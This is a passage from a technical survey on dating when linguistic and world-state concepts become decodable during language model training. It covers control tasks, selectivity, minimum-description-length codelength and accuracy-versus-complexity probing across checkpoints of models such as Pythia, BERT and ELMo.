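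In the control for the seven classification tasks, Wang and colleagues gave each word a random label, as in the original method. For the word statistics, they gave each single token, pair or triple a random value. They averaged the scores of three real fits and three control fits, then subtracted the control average from the real one to get selectivity. They dated each concept to the steepest rise in selectivity per unit of log training time. The date is the geometric mean of the checkpoints on either side of that rise, so a rise between steps 256 and 512 is dated to step 362.

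They wanted to compare this date with a signal from the training process itself. For any activation, one can calculate the gradient of the network's loss, which gives the direction in which a small change would affect the loss most. A fitted probe also picks out directions, those it uses to tell the classes apart. Let *U* be a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe's directions, and *g* the gradient at one position in a text. The share of the squared gradient that falls within the probe's directions is

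π = Σ‖*U*ᵀ*g*‖² / Σ‖*g*‖²

with both sums over many positions. A random set of *k* directions in *d* dimensions captures a share of *k*/*d* on average, so the study defines "optimization engagement" as log₂ of π divided by *k*/*d*. Concept Energy is this quantity for the real probe minus the same quantity for the control probe.

For example, the part-of-speech probe has 15 directions in the smaller model's 1,024 dimensions, so 15 random directions would capture about 1.5% of the squared gradient. If the real probe's directions captured 5.9% and the control probe's 2.9%, their engagement would be 2 and 1, and the Concept Energy would be 1. The measured median Concept Energy from step 64 on was 0.38, so the real probe's directions captured about 1.3 times as much as the control's.

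Wang and colleagues expected Concept Energy to peak before decoding improved fastest. They counted the two events as simultaneous if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart. The table gives the number of concepts for which the energy event came earlier, at the same time, or later:

| Energy event | Score used to date decoding | 410M model | 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | Selectivity | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
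| First clear peak | Raw score | 10 / 2 / 0 | 10 / 1 / 1 |
| Highest value | Selectivity | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total reached | Selectivity | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

Replacing selectivity with the raw score changed the order for only one concept in each model. Changing the definition of the energy event had a much larger effect, and with the last definition, the energy event came first for only a third of the concepts.

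The control made little difference to the dates because its scores hardly changed during training. For many concepts, including parts of speech and types of names, the selectivity curve was almost the raw curve shifted down, so the two necessarily rose most steeply at nearly the same point in training.

This is good evidence that raw scores would have been adequate for these linear probes, models and concepts, under this onset rule. But nobody could have known that without fitting the controls. The counts are also coarse, since a date can move by several checkpoints and stay on the same side of the energy event. We can infer little from this result about MLP probes, which can memorise far more, or about onset rules that use a share of the final score. The energy events also depended on the controls, even in the comparison with raw scores.

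The controls did matter for Concept Energy. When Wang and colleagues cut the part-of-speech probe's training data to between a quarter and a sixty-fourth of its original size, the peak of the uncorrected measure grew to 1.7–3.1 times its original value (the median across three layers). With the control subtracted, the peak stayed between 0.98 and 1.14 times its original value.

Selectivity was negative at every checkpoint in both models for two concepts, the distance to the governing word and the depth in the tree. Individual words are easy to read from these activations, so a random label for each word is easier to predict than a property that depends on the whole sentence. Selectivity still rose steadily, and the steepest-rise rule gave an onset date. A threshold of zero would have given none. A rule based on reaching 95% of the final value would not work either, because with a final value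 of −0.10 the threshold would be −0.095, which is higher than the final value. Wang and colleagues recommend treating the timing cautiously in such cases.

The controls for the word statistics have a different problem. No token, pair or triple appeared in both the training and the test data, so the control probe could not apply anything it had memorised. Its *R*² was negative throughout, so subtracting it raised selectivity above the real probe's score, in some cases above 1. The split already prevents the real probe from benefiting from memorising whole pairs and triples, so this control adds nothing.

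A probe can still memorise values for individual tokens under this split, because every token in the test pairs also appeared in training. The probes that He and colleagues trained for the larger of two numbers could exploit the same kind of gap. In the 1B model, the best *R*² for the log-probability of a token given the previous one was 0.82, but it was 0.63 when the target was only the part that the token's own frequency doesn't explain. For triples, the corresponding figures were 0.76 and 0.18. Much of what looks like knowledge of three-token sequences is therefore available from shorter ones, and a control task that assigns random values to whole triples can't reveal this.

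Combining layers can also produce a misleading date. For single-token frequency in the 1B model, selectivity rose fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five of the 14 usable layers, and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight others. Wang and colleagues averaged the layers' dates on a log scale, so the combined date falls between these two groups, when selectivity was rising fastest in almost none of the layers.

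An additional test on the 410M model probed whether the next verb should be singular or plural, using sentences with misleading nouns between the subject and the verb. Selectivity rose most steeply at step 297 and the energy peaked at step 357, which counts as simultaneous. The model's own grammatical choices improved fastest around step 1,414. But a lookup table that used only the last word before the verb scored 84.7%, compared with 66.9% for always giving the more common answer. This is probably because the intervening nouns always had the opposite number to the subject, so a plural noun just before the verb suggests a singular subject. The probe had reached 93% by about step 1,000. The point where the probe overtook the lookup table may be a more meaningful date for grammar than the steepest rise in selectivity, and the two need not coincide.

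### Control labels for a world state

A control task that gives each word a random label doesn't work well for a world state. The obvious equivalent in Othello would assign a random colour to each of the 60 possible moves, so that square E6 might count as black whenever the last move was C4. If a linear probe can read the last move from the activations, it can learn any such assignment, because it needs only one weight per move, and the control score would be close to 100%. Nanda and colleagues' probe for "mine" and "yours" would then have a selectivity near zero even though it reads the board almost perfectly.

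Giving each complete list of moves its own random label has the opposite problem. Games rarely repeat past the opening, so the test set would contain almost no lists from the probe's training set. The control score would stay at chance for every probe and checkpoint, as it did for the pairs and triples in Pythia.

A more useful control keeps the statistics of the world state but breaks its connection to the input. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) did this by shuffling whole trajectories, so that each sequence got the complete list of states from another sequence. The study trained small networks of several designs on three tasks with a running state: whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, the result of combining a series of permutations of three objects, and how deeply nested the current bracket is.

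The nesting depths after each bracket are 1, 2, 1, 0 for (()) and 1, 0, 1, 0 for ()(). Swapping the depths between the two sequences gives each one labels that have no connection to its own brackets but still follow a realistic course. Depth is always odd after an odd number of brackets, for example, so a probe can use position alone to rule out half the possible answers.

The control scores stayed very close to what a probe could get from position alone, which was 50.0% for odd or even, 17.7% for permutations and 24.2% for nesting depth. Uniform guessing among the 11 depths would give only 9.1%, so the control removes a substantial advantage that comes from position. The real probes reached 100% on depth, nearly 100% on odd or even, and at least 93.8% on permutations. Jiang ran these controls on each layer of finished networks, not on successive checkpoints. The control scores did not vary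 systematically between layers.

Shuffling whole trajectories can also reveal a bad train-test split. Suppose a researcher splits Othello data by position instead of by game, so that move 20 of a game is in the training set and move 21 is in the test set. If E6's status stays the same on 95% of moves, a probe that can identify the game can repeat the previous move's label and be right about 95% of the time. This also works when the labels come from another game's trajectory, so the control score would be very high. If the labels were shuffled separately at each move, consecutive labels would no longer be related, and the control score would not reveal the problem. Jiang avoided this problem by assigning whole sequences to either training or testing.

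When a probe reads only one position, shuffling the labels at that position is enough for a control. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained transformers to follow a chain of links around a ring of 16 nodes. Each prompt listed the links in random order, then asked which node lies a given number of steps from a starting node. They used probes to predict every node along the way from the activations just before the answer. With shuffled labels, the probes scored at most 19%, compared with 6.3% for guessing.

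Sesodia and colleagues defined onset as the first layer, rather than the first training step, where selectivity reaches 0.5. In a transformer that runs the same four layers eight times, the nodes of a four-step path became decodable one after another, a few layers apart. In an ordinary 32-layer transformer that also solved the task, no node beyond the start was decodable in the first 25 layers, and all of them became decodable between layers 26 and 30. The same rule would work across checkpoints for a fixed layer. Since the control score was at most 0.19, a selectivity of 0.5 corresponds to an accuracy between 0.50 and 0.69 on the real task, so the control could shift the onset date by at most the time accuracy takes to rise from 0.50 to 0.69.

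### What shuffled labels can't detect

These controls show whether a probe is using position, label frequencies or a leak between training and test data, but not whether it has learned the rule that produces the state. A probe that could replay an entire Othello game would score at the baseline on shuffled trajectories, so its selectivity would be high even at step 0. Jin and Rinard's altered command meanings are a better test of whether the probe has learned the rule.

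Nesting depth illustrates the problem. Jiang plotted probe scores during training for a single run and found that depth was almost perfectly readable from the transformer's activations at the first checkpoint, step 195. Subtracting the control score of 24% still leaves a selectivity of about 76 points, so almost any threshold would put the onset there. But depth is just the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. A linear probe can compute this from any activations that keep a count of the brackets, and a network may need very little training to keep such a count. Probing at step 0 would show how much of the result was available before training, which the control with shuffled labels can't show.

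For a harder property, Jiang removed such shortcuts from the test data. The probe had to identify the type of the most recent bracket still open, at points where that bracket had appeared at least eight symbols earlier. Guessing would give 50%. A probe given only the current symbol scored 49.6% and one given only the position scored 49.9%, but one given the counts of each bracket type scored 75.5%. Jiang therefore also tested the probes on examples matched for these counts and for the last four symbols, where the baselines scored exactly 50%.

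On these matched examples, a probe on the third layer of a transformer trained to predict the open bracket's type reached 96.1% accuracy. With the same inputs, a probe on the third layer of a transformer trained to predict nesting depth reached 54.3%. Using matched examples like these at successive checkpoints would keep a probe from scoring well just because the network had started counting brackets. But they remove only the shortcuts the researcher has thought of, and may leave less data for the test.

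### Whether the network uses what the probe reads

High selectivity also doesn't show that the network uses the information by the date of onset. A common test is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and measure how much worse the network performs. Jiang found that this doesn't remove the information. A refitted probe was as accurate after the deletion as before, for example 98.8% compared with 98.7% for odd or even in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that updates a running memory. The information was still available in other directions, so the size of the drop in performance doesn't show whether the network needed it.

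The study then deleted directions one at a time, refitting the probe after each deletion, until the probe was at chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. Deleting that many dimensions can damage a network whatever they contain, so Jiang also deleted random sets of the same size. For the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, deleting the probe's directions removed 78% to 98% of the network's accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and design. Deleting random directions removed at most 4%. For nesting depth, random deletions of that size were also destructive, so only a comparison with fewer deletions was informative. The transformer lost 83% when 32 of the probe's directions were deleted, compared with 4% for 32 random directions.

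Mamba on the odd-or-even task was the exception, with an average loss of 46% and large differences between runs. In one run, deleting 23 directions reduced the probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to chance, but the network still solved the task. It may have held the state in a nonlinear form or computed it elsewhere. Repeating this test at each checkpoint could show when a network starts to depend on the information, which may differ from the onset date that selectivity gives.

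## Minimum description length as a way to date onset

A control task measures how much a probe can memorise, but not how much it had to learn to solve the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring this directly by replacing accuracy with codelength, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe needs thousands of examples or many precise weights before it predicts the labels, the code is long, however accurate the probe becomes. Codelength can therefore fall during the model's training even when a strong probe is almost as accurate at step 0 as at the end.

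### Sending labels to someone who has the activations

Suppose Alice has the activations and labels for *n* examples, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, she can use a uniform code, which takes log₂ *K* bits per label, where *K* is the number of possible labels. For 1,024 binary labels, the total is 1,024 bits.

A shared probe makes the message shorter. If the probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, a suitable code uses −log₂ *p* bits for that label. That is 0.15 bits when *p* is 0.9, 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and 3.3 bits when *p* is 0.1. The sum over all labels is the cross-entropy loss, in bits, that researchers already minimise when they fit a probe.

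But Alice fitted her probe to labels that Bob doesn't have, so he can't reproduce it, and the message has to include it in some form. Otherwise, with a probe that had memorised every label, sending the labels would take no bits. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) traces this trade-off to Jorma Rissanen, who introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978. Under this principle, the best explanation of a set of data is the one that gives the shortest description of it. Voita and Titov used two codes, which account for the probe in different ways.

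### The variational code

Alice could send the probe's weights first and then the labels. If she used 8 bits for each weight, a linear probe with 512 weights would take 4,096 bits, four times as many as sending the 1,024 labels without a probe. Most of that precision would be wasted if small changes to the weights hardly affect the predictions.

The variational code makes each weight only as precise as it needs to be. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights. Instead of a single set of weights, Alice then fits a second distribution, β, to the data. The codelength is

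*L* = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)]

The KL divergence, KL(β ‖ α), measures in bits how far β is from the prior, and this is the cost of the probe. The other term is the cost of the labels, averaged over weights drawn from β. Alice chooses β to minimise the sum, so she makes a weight more precise only if this saves more bits on the labels than it costs. (To reach this cost in principle, she uses bits from another message to choose the weights, and Bob recovers those bits afterwards.)

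If a weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β is Gaussian with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, encoding the weight takes log₂(1/*s*) + (*s*² + *m*² − 1)/(2 ln 2) bits. An unnecessary weight can stay at the prior and takes no bits. A weight with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 9.1 bits. Voita and Titov used a different prior, which favours weights of zero, so fitting the probe also removes unnecessary hidden units.

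### The online code

With the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's form, its initial random weights and the training procedure, and divide the examples into blocks. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code. Both of them then fit the same probe to that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second one. They refit the probe to the first two blocks together, use it for the third, and continue until Bob has every label. If the blocks end at examples *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *n*, the codelength is

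*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe fitted to the first *t*ᵢ labels gives to the next block.

Here is the calculation for 1,024 two-way labels and two invented checkpoints, A and B:

| Labels | Number in block | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 64 | 1.00 | 64.0 | 1.00 | 64.0 |
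| 65–128 | 64 | 0.90 | 57.6 | 0.40 | 25.6 |
| 129–256 | 128 | 0.70 | 89.6 | 0.20 | 25.6 |
| 257–512 | 256 | 0.40 | 102.4 | 0.12 | 30.7 |
| 513–1,024 | 512 | 0.10 | 51.2 | 0.10 | 51.2 |
| All | 1,024 | | 364.8 | | 197.1 |

A probe fitted to the first 512 labels and tested on the rest would have the same loss at both checkpoints. The code lengths differ by 168 bits because the probe needs fewer labels to reach a low loss on B's activations.

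The total codelength also gives an estimate of the number of bits needed to describe the probe. If a probe fitted to all 1,024 labels still has a loss of 0.10 bits per label, the labels account for 102 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the remainder, 262 bits for A and 95 for B, as the description of the probe. This is only an interpretation, since the online code encodes only labels, not the probe's weights.

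Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have since proved a version of it in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. On average, the remainder is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, provided that the final model fits its training labels almost perfectly. A large MLP probe may meet this condition, but a linear probe with many more examples than dimensions often doesn't, so the subtraction is still a rule of thumb for such a probe.

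The online code takes little enough compute to repeat at every checkpoint. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data, roughly doubling each time, so the ten fits together use about as many examples as one fit to the whole data set.

### Codelength when accuracy is misleading

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech and control tasks on ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 is ELMo's embedding layer, which gives a word the same vector in every context. These are the accuracies in per cent and the codelengths in thousands of bits (kbits):

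| Layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Variational: real | Variational: control | Online: real | Online: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its selectivity is −2.6. This is probably because a word's vector completely determines its random tag, whereas its real tag can depend on the context. The variational code is still 104 kbits longer for the random tags, because the probe has to memorise them word by word, while real tags follow patterns that carry over from one word to another. Fitting the code reduced the probe's two hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

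Ranking by codelength was also more stable than ranking by accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy failed to separate the real task from the control correctly in eight of ten versions of the probe, while codelength separated them correctly in all ten. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48 against 97.31) but less accurate with another (97.38 against 97.48), while the codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart. This stability would help with dating onset, where differences between neighbouring checkpoints can be just as small.

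In another experiment, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the embeddings had random weights. Part-of-speech accuracy at layer 1 was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, a difference of 2.1 points. The online code was 192 kbits for the trained network and 294 kbits for the random one, so training shortened it by 35%. A codelength curve therefore has more room to change than an accuracy curve. But the random copy kept ELMo's trained embeddings, so a real step-0 network would probably have needed a longer code.

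The two codes agree on most rankings but not on the size of the improvement. This table divides the trained network's codelength by the random network's, for layer 1:

| Task | Accuracy: trained / random | Online ratio | Variational ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 / 77.6 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Who did what to whom | 91.9 / 84.4 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
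| Type of name | 95.0 / 93.5 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

With a threshold ratio of 0.70, the trained network would count as representing parts of speech, phrases and roles under the online code, but only phrases under the variational code. For coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing) at layer 2, even the direction of the difference depends on the code. The trained network has a shorter codelength than the random one under the online code (55 against 65 kbits), but a longer one under the variational code (56.8 against 54.3 kbits). A date based on a fixed ratio should therefore be reported with the name of the code.

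### Reading a date from the codelength ratio

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, turned codelength into a curve over training. They divided the codelength at each checkpoint by the codelength of the same network at step 0:

*r*ₜ = *L*ₜ / *L*₀

The ratio starts at 1 and falls as the labels take fewer bits to send. At 0.60, they take 40% fewer bits than before training. An onset rule works as it does for accuracy, except that it detects a fall instead of a rise.

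Suppose the untrained network in the earlier example needs 520 bits. The ratio is then 0.70 at checkpoint A and 0.38 at checkpoint B. With a threshold of 0.50, the onset comes after A, even though a probe with enough labels predicts the property as well at A as at B. The onset date marks when the property became easy to learn from the activations, which can be well after it became readable.

Dividing by a constant *L*₀, like subtracting a constant baseline, doesn't move the point of steepest change, but it makes thresholds comparable between tasks. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) used the uniform code as the reference for finished models, dividing its length by the codelength to get a compression score. On this scale, the online part-of-speech code for ELMo scores 58.8, but the network with random layers already scores 38.5, so a threshold of 30 would be met without any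 training above the embeddings.

### Nine tasks over two million steps of BERT

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues applied the variational code to five BERT training runs, each two million steps long and started from different weights. The first public checkpoint after step 0 came at step 20,000, when many scores had nearly reached their final values. They therefore retrained the start of each run and saved another 29 checkpoints, including one every 100 steps from step 100 to step 1,000. At every checkpoint they fitted linear probes for nine tasks, including parts of speech, names, sentiment and question answering. Each probe learned a weighted average of all the layers, so the dates don't refer to any particular layer.

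Probes on the untrained networks already scored above 60% F1 on parts of speech and coreference, probably by memorising labels for individual words. F1 then rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Parts of speech and topic reached 90% of their final F1 in that period, while grammatical relations and coreference levelled off at about 100,000 steps. Codelength showed the same main phase of learning, so a rule that dates onset by the steepest change should give similar dates with either measure for most tasks.

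Codelength and F1 differ more at the end of learning. Part-of-speech F1 had levelled off by about step 10,000, but the codelength continued to fall. A rule that requires 95% of the total improvement would therefore date onset later by codelength than by F1. The network may have been arranging parts of speech more consistently, so that a simpler probe could read them, or the probe may have become more confident in predictions that were already correct. The total codelength doesn't distinguish these explanations, but its two parts might.

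*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) compares models trained on different amounts of text, splitting codelength into the part that describes the probe and the part that describes the labels given the probe. It found that most of the fall in total codelength came with fewer than 100 million words. On many tasks, though, the probe's part began to fall only above a certain amount of text. Applying the same split to checkpoints could give one date for when the labels become predictable and another for when a simpler probe can predict them.

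The probe's form limited the result most clearly in question answering. The probe had to mark which words of a passage belonged to the answer, and its F1 stayed mostly around 50%, the random baseline. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute this to the linear probe being too simple for the task. Codelength still improved during training.

A probe's codelength can fall while its F1 stays the same. Suppose 2% of words belong to an answer. A probe that gives every word a 2% probability has a codelength of 0.141 bits per word. If it later picks out a tenth of the words as more likely, and 16% of those belong to an answer, its codelength falls by 29%, to 0.100 bits per word. Its best guess for every word is still "not in the answer", so its F1, averaged over the two classes, stays at 49.5%. It would therefore be misleading to call the fall in codelength the onset of question answering, even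 though the fall is real.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also fine-tuned whole networks, which acts as an extremely strong probe. For parts of speech, even an untrained network reached the final score after fine-tuning. Dating onset by fine-tuned scores would therefore place it at step 0, although codelength with a linear probe showed a clear phase of learning later.

### The same method on Pythia

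*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study to use codelength across checkpoints. It covers ten training runs, nine of them new, for each of five Pythia model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and applies the variational probes to seven of the BERT tasks. Both F1 and the codelength ratio began to improve around step 1,000 and had settled by about step 10,000. The ratio's curves were very similar across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.98.

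For tasks about meaning, such as names and sentiment, the final ratio was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the models with more than 100 million parameters than in the smaller ones. A fixed threshold could therefore date onset earlier in a larger model, or find no onset in a smaller one, even if both improved fastest at the same time. A rule based on the steepest fall in the ratio would be less sensitive to this difference.

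As van der Wal and colleagues note, these phases come at about the same training steps as in BERT, but the models have seen very different amounts of text by then. By step 10,000, a Pythia model has processed about 20 billion tokens, about 150 times the 133 million that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues give for BERT at the same step. The agreement in steps could reflect the number of updates or the learning-rate schedule, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of model need the same amount of text.

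In both studies, F1 would have given much the same date for the main phase of learning. This agreement makes the date more credible, but it also means the results don't show that codelength can correct a false date. With the linear probes, F1 had plenty of room to rise. A harder test would use an MLP that scores almost as well at step 0 as at the end, and check whether its codelength still gives a consistent onset.

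*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) used the online code to measure codelength on a finished time-series model, and included a control task. Instead of refitting the probe from scratch for each block, it updated one probe continuously and mixed older examples into each new batch. This shortcut could save time across hundreds of checkpoints, but the codelength would then depend partly on how the researcher chose the older examples.

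### The prior and the probe family still matter

The choice of probe still matters when measuring codelength, because the number of bits depends on how Alice and Bob agree to encode the probe. With the Gaussian prior from earlier, a weight of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 9.1 bits to encode. If every activation grew tenfold during training, a weight of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.01 would give the same predictions and take only 6.0 bits. The codelength would fall even though the activations kept the same arrangement.

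The prior that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used largely avoids this problem because it has no preferred scale. But it is improper (its total probability is infinite instead of one), so it fixes the codelength only up to an added constant. Grünwald and Roos warn that researchers can't use improper priors directly to compare models. Adding the same constant at every checkpoint wouldn't move the steepest fall, but it would change the ratio. Adding 100 bits to both codes, for example, would raise checkpoint A's ratio from 0.70 to 0.75.

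The online code has no explicit prior, but the training procedure can have the same effect. In an example from Grünwald and Roos, Alice predicts each coin toss from the earlier ones. After h heads in n tosses, she sets the probability of heads to (h + 1/2)/(n + 1). This gives exactly the same codelength as a particular prior over the coin's bias. A neural probe's initial weights, learning rate and stopping rule all influence what it predicts from a few examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence explicit in its definitions and recommends keeping the procedure fixed when comparing codes.

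Voita and Titov's results across ten probe settings are evidence that the choice of setting need not change a ranking. But they tested only MLPs, and even when two probes rank all the checkpoints in the same order, their scores can cross a threshold at different steps.

A long code, like low accuracy, can result from a mismatch between the labels and the way the network represents the feature. With colour labels, a linear probe on Othello-GPT needs a long code however clearly the network represents "mine" and "yours". An MLP can learn to convert these into colours, but it needs extra labels to do so, which lengthens its code. Codelength is therefore better at correcting onset dates that are too early than ones that are too late.

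### How the amount of labelled data changes the date

Codelength also depends on how many labels Alice sends. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a curve that plots a probe's expected loss against the number of labels used to fit it. The loss on held-out data is the height of the curve at *n* labels, and the online codelength is the area under it up to *n*. The ranking of two representations can therefore reverse as *n* grows, if a probe learns faster from one but eventually reaches a lower loss on the other.

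They found such a reversal in ELMo. With 461 part-of-speech labels, the embedding layer had the shortest code (885, against 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2). With 474,838 labels, it had the longest (92,403), and layer 1 had the shortest (52,649). If two checkpoints differed in this way, the codelength could rise between them when measured on a small data set and fall when measured on a large one.

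More data can also remove an onset. Suppose the probes on checkpoints A and B and on the untrained network all stay at 0.10 bits per label after the first 1,024 labels. With 100,000 labels, the code lengths are 10,262 bits for A, 10,095 for B and 10,418 for the untrained network. B's ratio rises from 0.38 to 0.97, so it is no longer below a threshold of 0.50. B's code is still 323 bits shorter than the untrained network's, but the later labels make up almost all of both codes. In practice the effect may be much weaker, because the loss can keep falling with more data and can level off at different values. Voita and Titov's part-of-speech ratio was 0.65 with about two million labels.

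Whitney and colleagues proposed two measures that stop depending on *n* once there is enough data. Both start from a target loss, ε, which defines success on the task. Surplus description length adds up only the loss above the target:

SDL = Σᵢ max(0, *L*(*i*) − ε)

where *L*(*i*) is the expected loss of a probe fitted to *i* labels. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of labels from which a probe reaches the target.

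With a target of 0.20 bits, checkpoint A has a surplus of 211 bits and B has one of 64. The smallest block size in the table that reaches the target is 512 labels for A and 128 for B. Adding 99,000 labels at 0.10 bits each changes none of these numbers. An onset rule could pick the first checkpoint from which a probe reaches a loss of 0.20 with at most 200 labels, a condition that only B would meet.

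These measures can also show that the data are insufficient. On the small ELMo data set, no layer reached Whitney and colleagues' target of 0.1, so they could report only that each needed more than 461 labels. On the large data set, layer 1 needed 237,967 labels and layer 2 needed 474,838, while the embedding layer didn't reach the target. At an early checkpoint, such a result would mean "no onset yet", which is better than ranking the checkpoint by an incomplete learning curve. But the researcher still has to choose the target, and Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that both measures depend on the probe and how it learns.

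Donoway and colleagues avoid choosing a target by subtracting the final probe's own test loss for every label. They developed the measure, excess description length, to study what a model learns from fine-tuning. It is close to zero for completely random labels, because the probe learns nothing that applies to new examples. It would also be close to zero for an untrained network if the activations contained nothing usable. With a final loss of 0.10, the excess would be 262 bits at A and 95 at B. The curve would rise when the property first became learnable and fall as it became easier to learn. This makes the measure awkward for dating onset, because a low value could mean either that the property is not yet learnable or that it is already easy to learn. Plotting the test loss beside the curve would distinguish the two cases.

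With a small data set, the order of the labels also adds noise. A probe trained on an unusual first block can predict the next block poorly, which increases the codelength. Researchers can reduce this noise by using the same set of orders at every checkpoint and averaging the codelength over them.

### Curves without an onset

Codelength may fall gradually throughout training because it can register improvements that accuracy misses. Suppose the ratio is 1.00 at step 1,000 and falls by 0.05 every time the number of steps doubles, until it reaches 0.70 at step 64,000. A threshold of 0.80 puts the onset at step 16,000, and a threshold of 0.70 puts it at step 64,000. The steepest-fall rule gives no onset, because the ratio falls by the same amount in every interval. With real measurements, noise would determine which interval had the steepest fall.

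BERT and Pythia don't fit this pattern, because most of their improvement came within a tenfold increase in steps. Their curves still have long tails, especially for tasks where codelength keeps improving after F1 has stopped improving. To check for an onset, researchers can fit a straight line and a curve with a bend to the ratio against log time, then compare how well each fits new runs. They can also report how long the change took. In the invented example, the middle 80% of the fall lasts from about step 1,500 to step 42,000, a 28-fold increase, and that range describes the curve better than any single step.

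Even a sharp fall in codelength only shows when there was a change in what a probe can learn. Wang and colleagues, who used selectivity rather than codelength to date onset in Pythia, note that nobody has independently validated the assumption that changes in a probe's performance directly reflect what the network is acquiring. They were discussing accuracy curves, but dating onset from codelength curves requires the same assumption.

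## Accuracy-versus-complexity curves across checkpoints

Codelength adds the bits needed to describe a probe to the bits needed to encode the labels given its predictions, which fixes one trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. *Pareto Probing*, by Pimentel and colleagues, keeps the two separate by fitting many probes of different complexity to the same activations and plotting accuracy against complexity. The paper did this for finished models, but the same plot at every checkpoint would show when the representation seems to appear at each level of probe complexity, so a researcher wouldn't have to choose one probe in advance.

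### Why accuracy or simplicity alone is not enough

Choosing the most accurate probe leads back to the unlimited probe, whose score depends on the input, not the network. Choosing the simplest probe also fails. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with two encodings that contain nothing about context: a one-hot encoding, which only identifies the word, and a random encoding, which gives each word an arbitrary fixed vector. They wrote that if only simple probes counted, these two would almost always seem to encode more grammar than BERT, which makes no sense.

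This happens because these tasks can often be solved from a word's identity alone. A dictionary that gives each English word its most common part of speech is right 86% of the time. A similar dictionary that labels the grammatical link between two words is right 68% of the time. A very simple probe can't use much more than the word's identity, and the one-hot encoding supplies only that, while BERT mixes it with context. The comparison may also favor the one-hot encoding because the researchers trained its vectors along with the probe but counted only the probe's own weights as complexity.

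The same thing could happen during training. An untrained network's activations may identify each word clearly, so the simplest probe does well. If training then mixes in context, that probe's score can fall while the network is learning grammar, and the onset measured with it would come late or not at all.

### Three measures of complexity

The rank of a linear probe's weight table, *W*, is the number of independent weighted sums behind its scores, so a rank-1 probe has only one. The nuclear norm adds up the singular values of *W*, which measure how strongly it responds in each independent direction:

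‖*W*‖\* = Σ σᵢ(*W*)

If the probe's weight matrix *W* has singular values 3, 1 and 0.1, its rank is 3 and its nuclear norm is 4.1. Removing the smallest value lowers the rank to 2 but the norm only to 4. Pimentel and colleagues set the rank directly, and controlled the norm by adding λ‖*W*‖\* to the loss for many values of λ. A limit on rank rules out some functions, whereas the penalty only discourages them.

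Neither measure works for comparing a linear probe with an MLP, so Pimentel and colleagues shuffled the labels and measured how many of them a probe could memorise. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, this method gives each occurrence of a word its own random label and scores the probe on its training data. A probe with more capacity will fit more of these labels in training, though no probe can predict them on new data. In another version they also shuffled the words, so that the probe couldn't use the structure of real sentences to memorise the labels.

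### The frontier and its area

A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes illustrate this, if we use accuracy on the control task, which measures memorisation, in place of complexity. The linear probe of rank 10 is at the simple end, with 64.0% on the control task and 97.0% on the real one. The MLP with dropout is at the other end, with 93.4% and 97.5%, so control accuracy rises by 29.4 points along the frontier and tagging accuracy by only 0.5. The MLP with 10 hidden units has no advantage over the unrestricted linear probe, which is just as accurate and memorises less.

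Pimentel and colleagues found similarly flat frontiers for parts of speech and grammatical links, and concluded that these tasks were too easy to be informative. They proposed dependency parsing instead, in which the probe has to find, for every word in a sentence, the word it depends on. To summarise each frontier they used its hypervolume, which for two measures is the area under the frontier up to a fixed maximum complexity. These are the results for parsing, with memorisation of shuffled labels as the measure of complexity:

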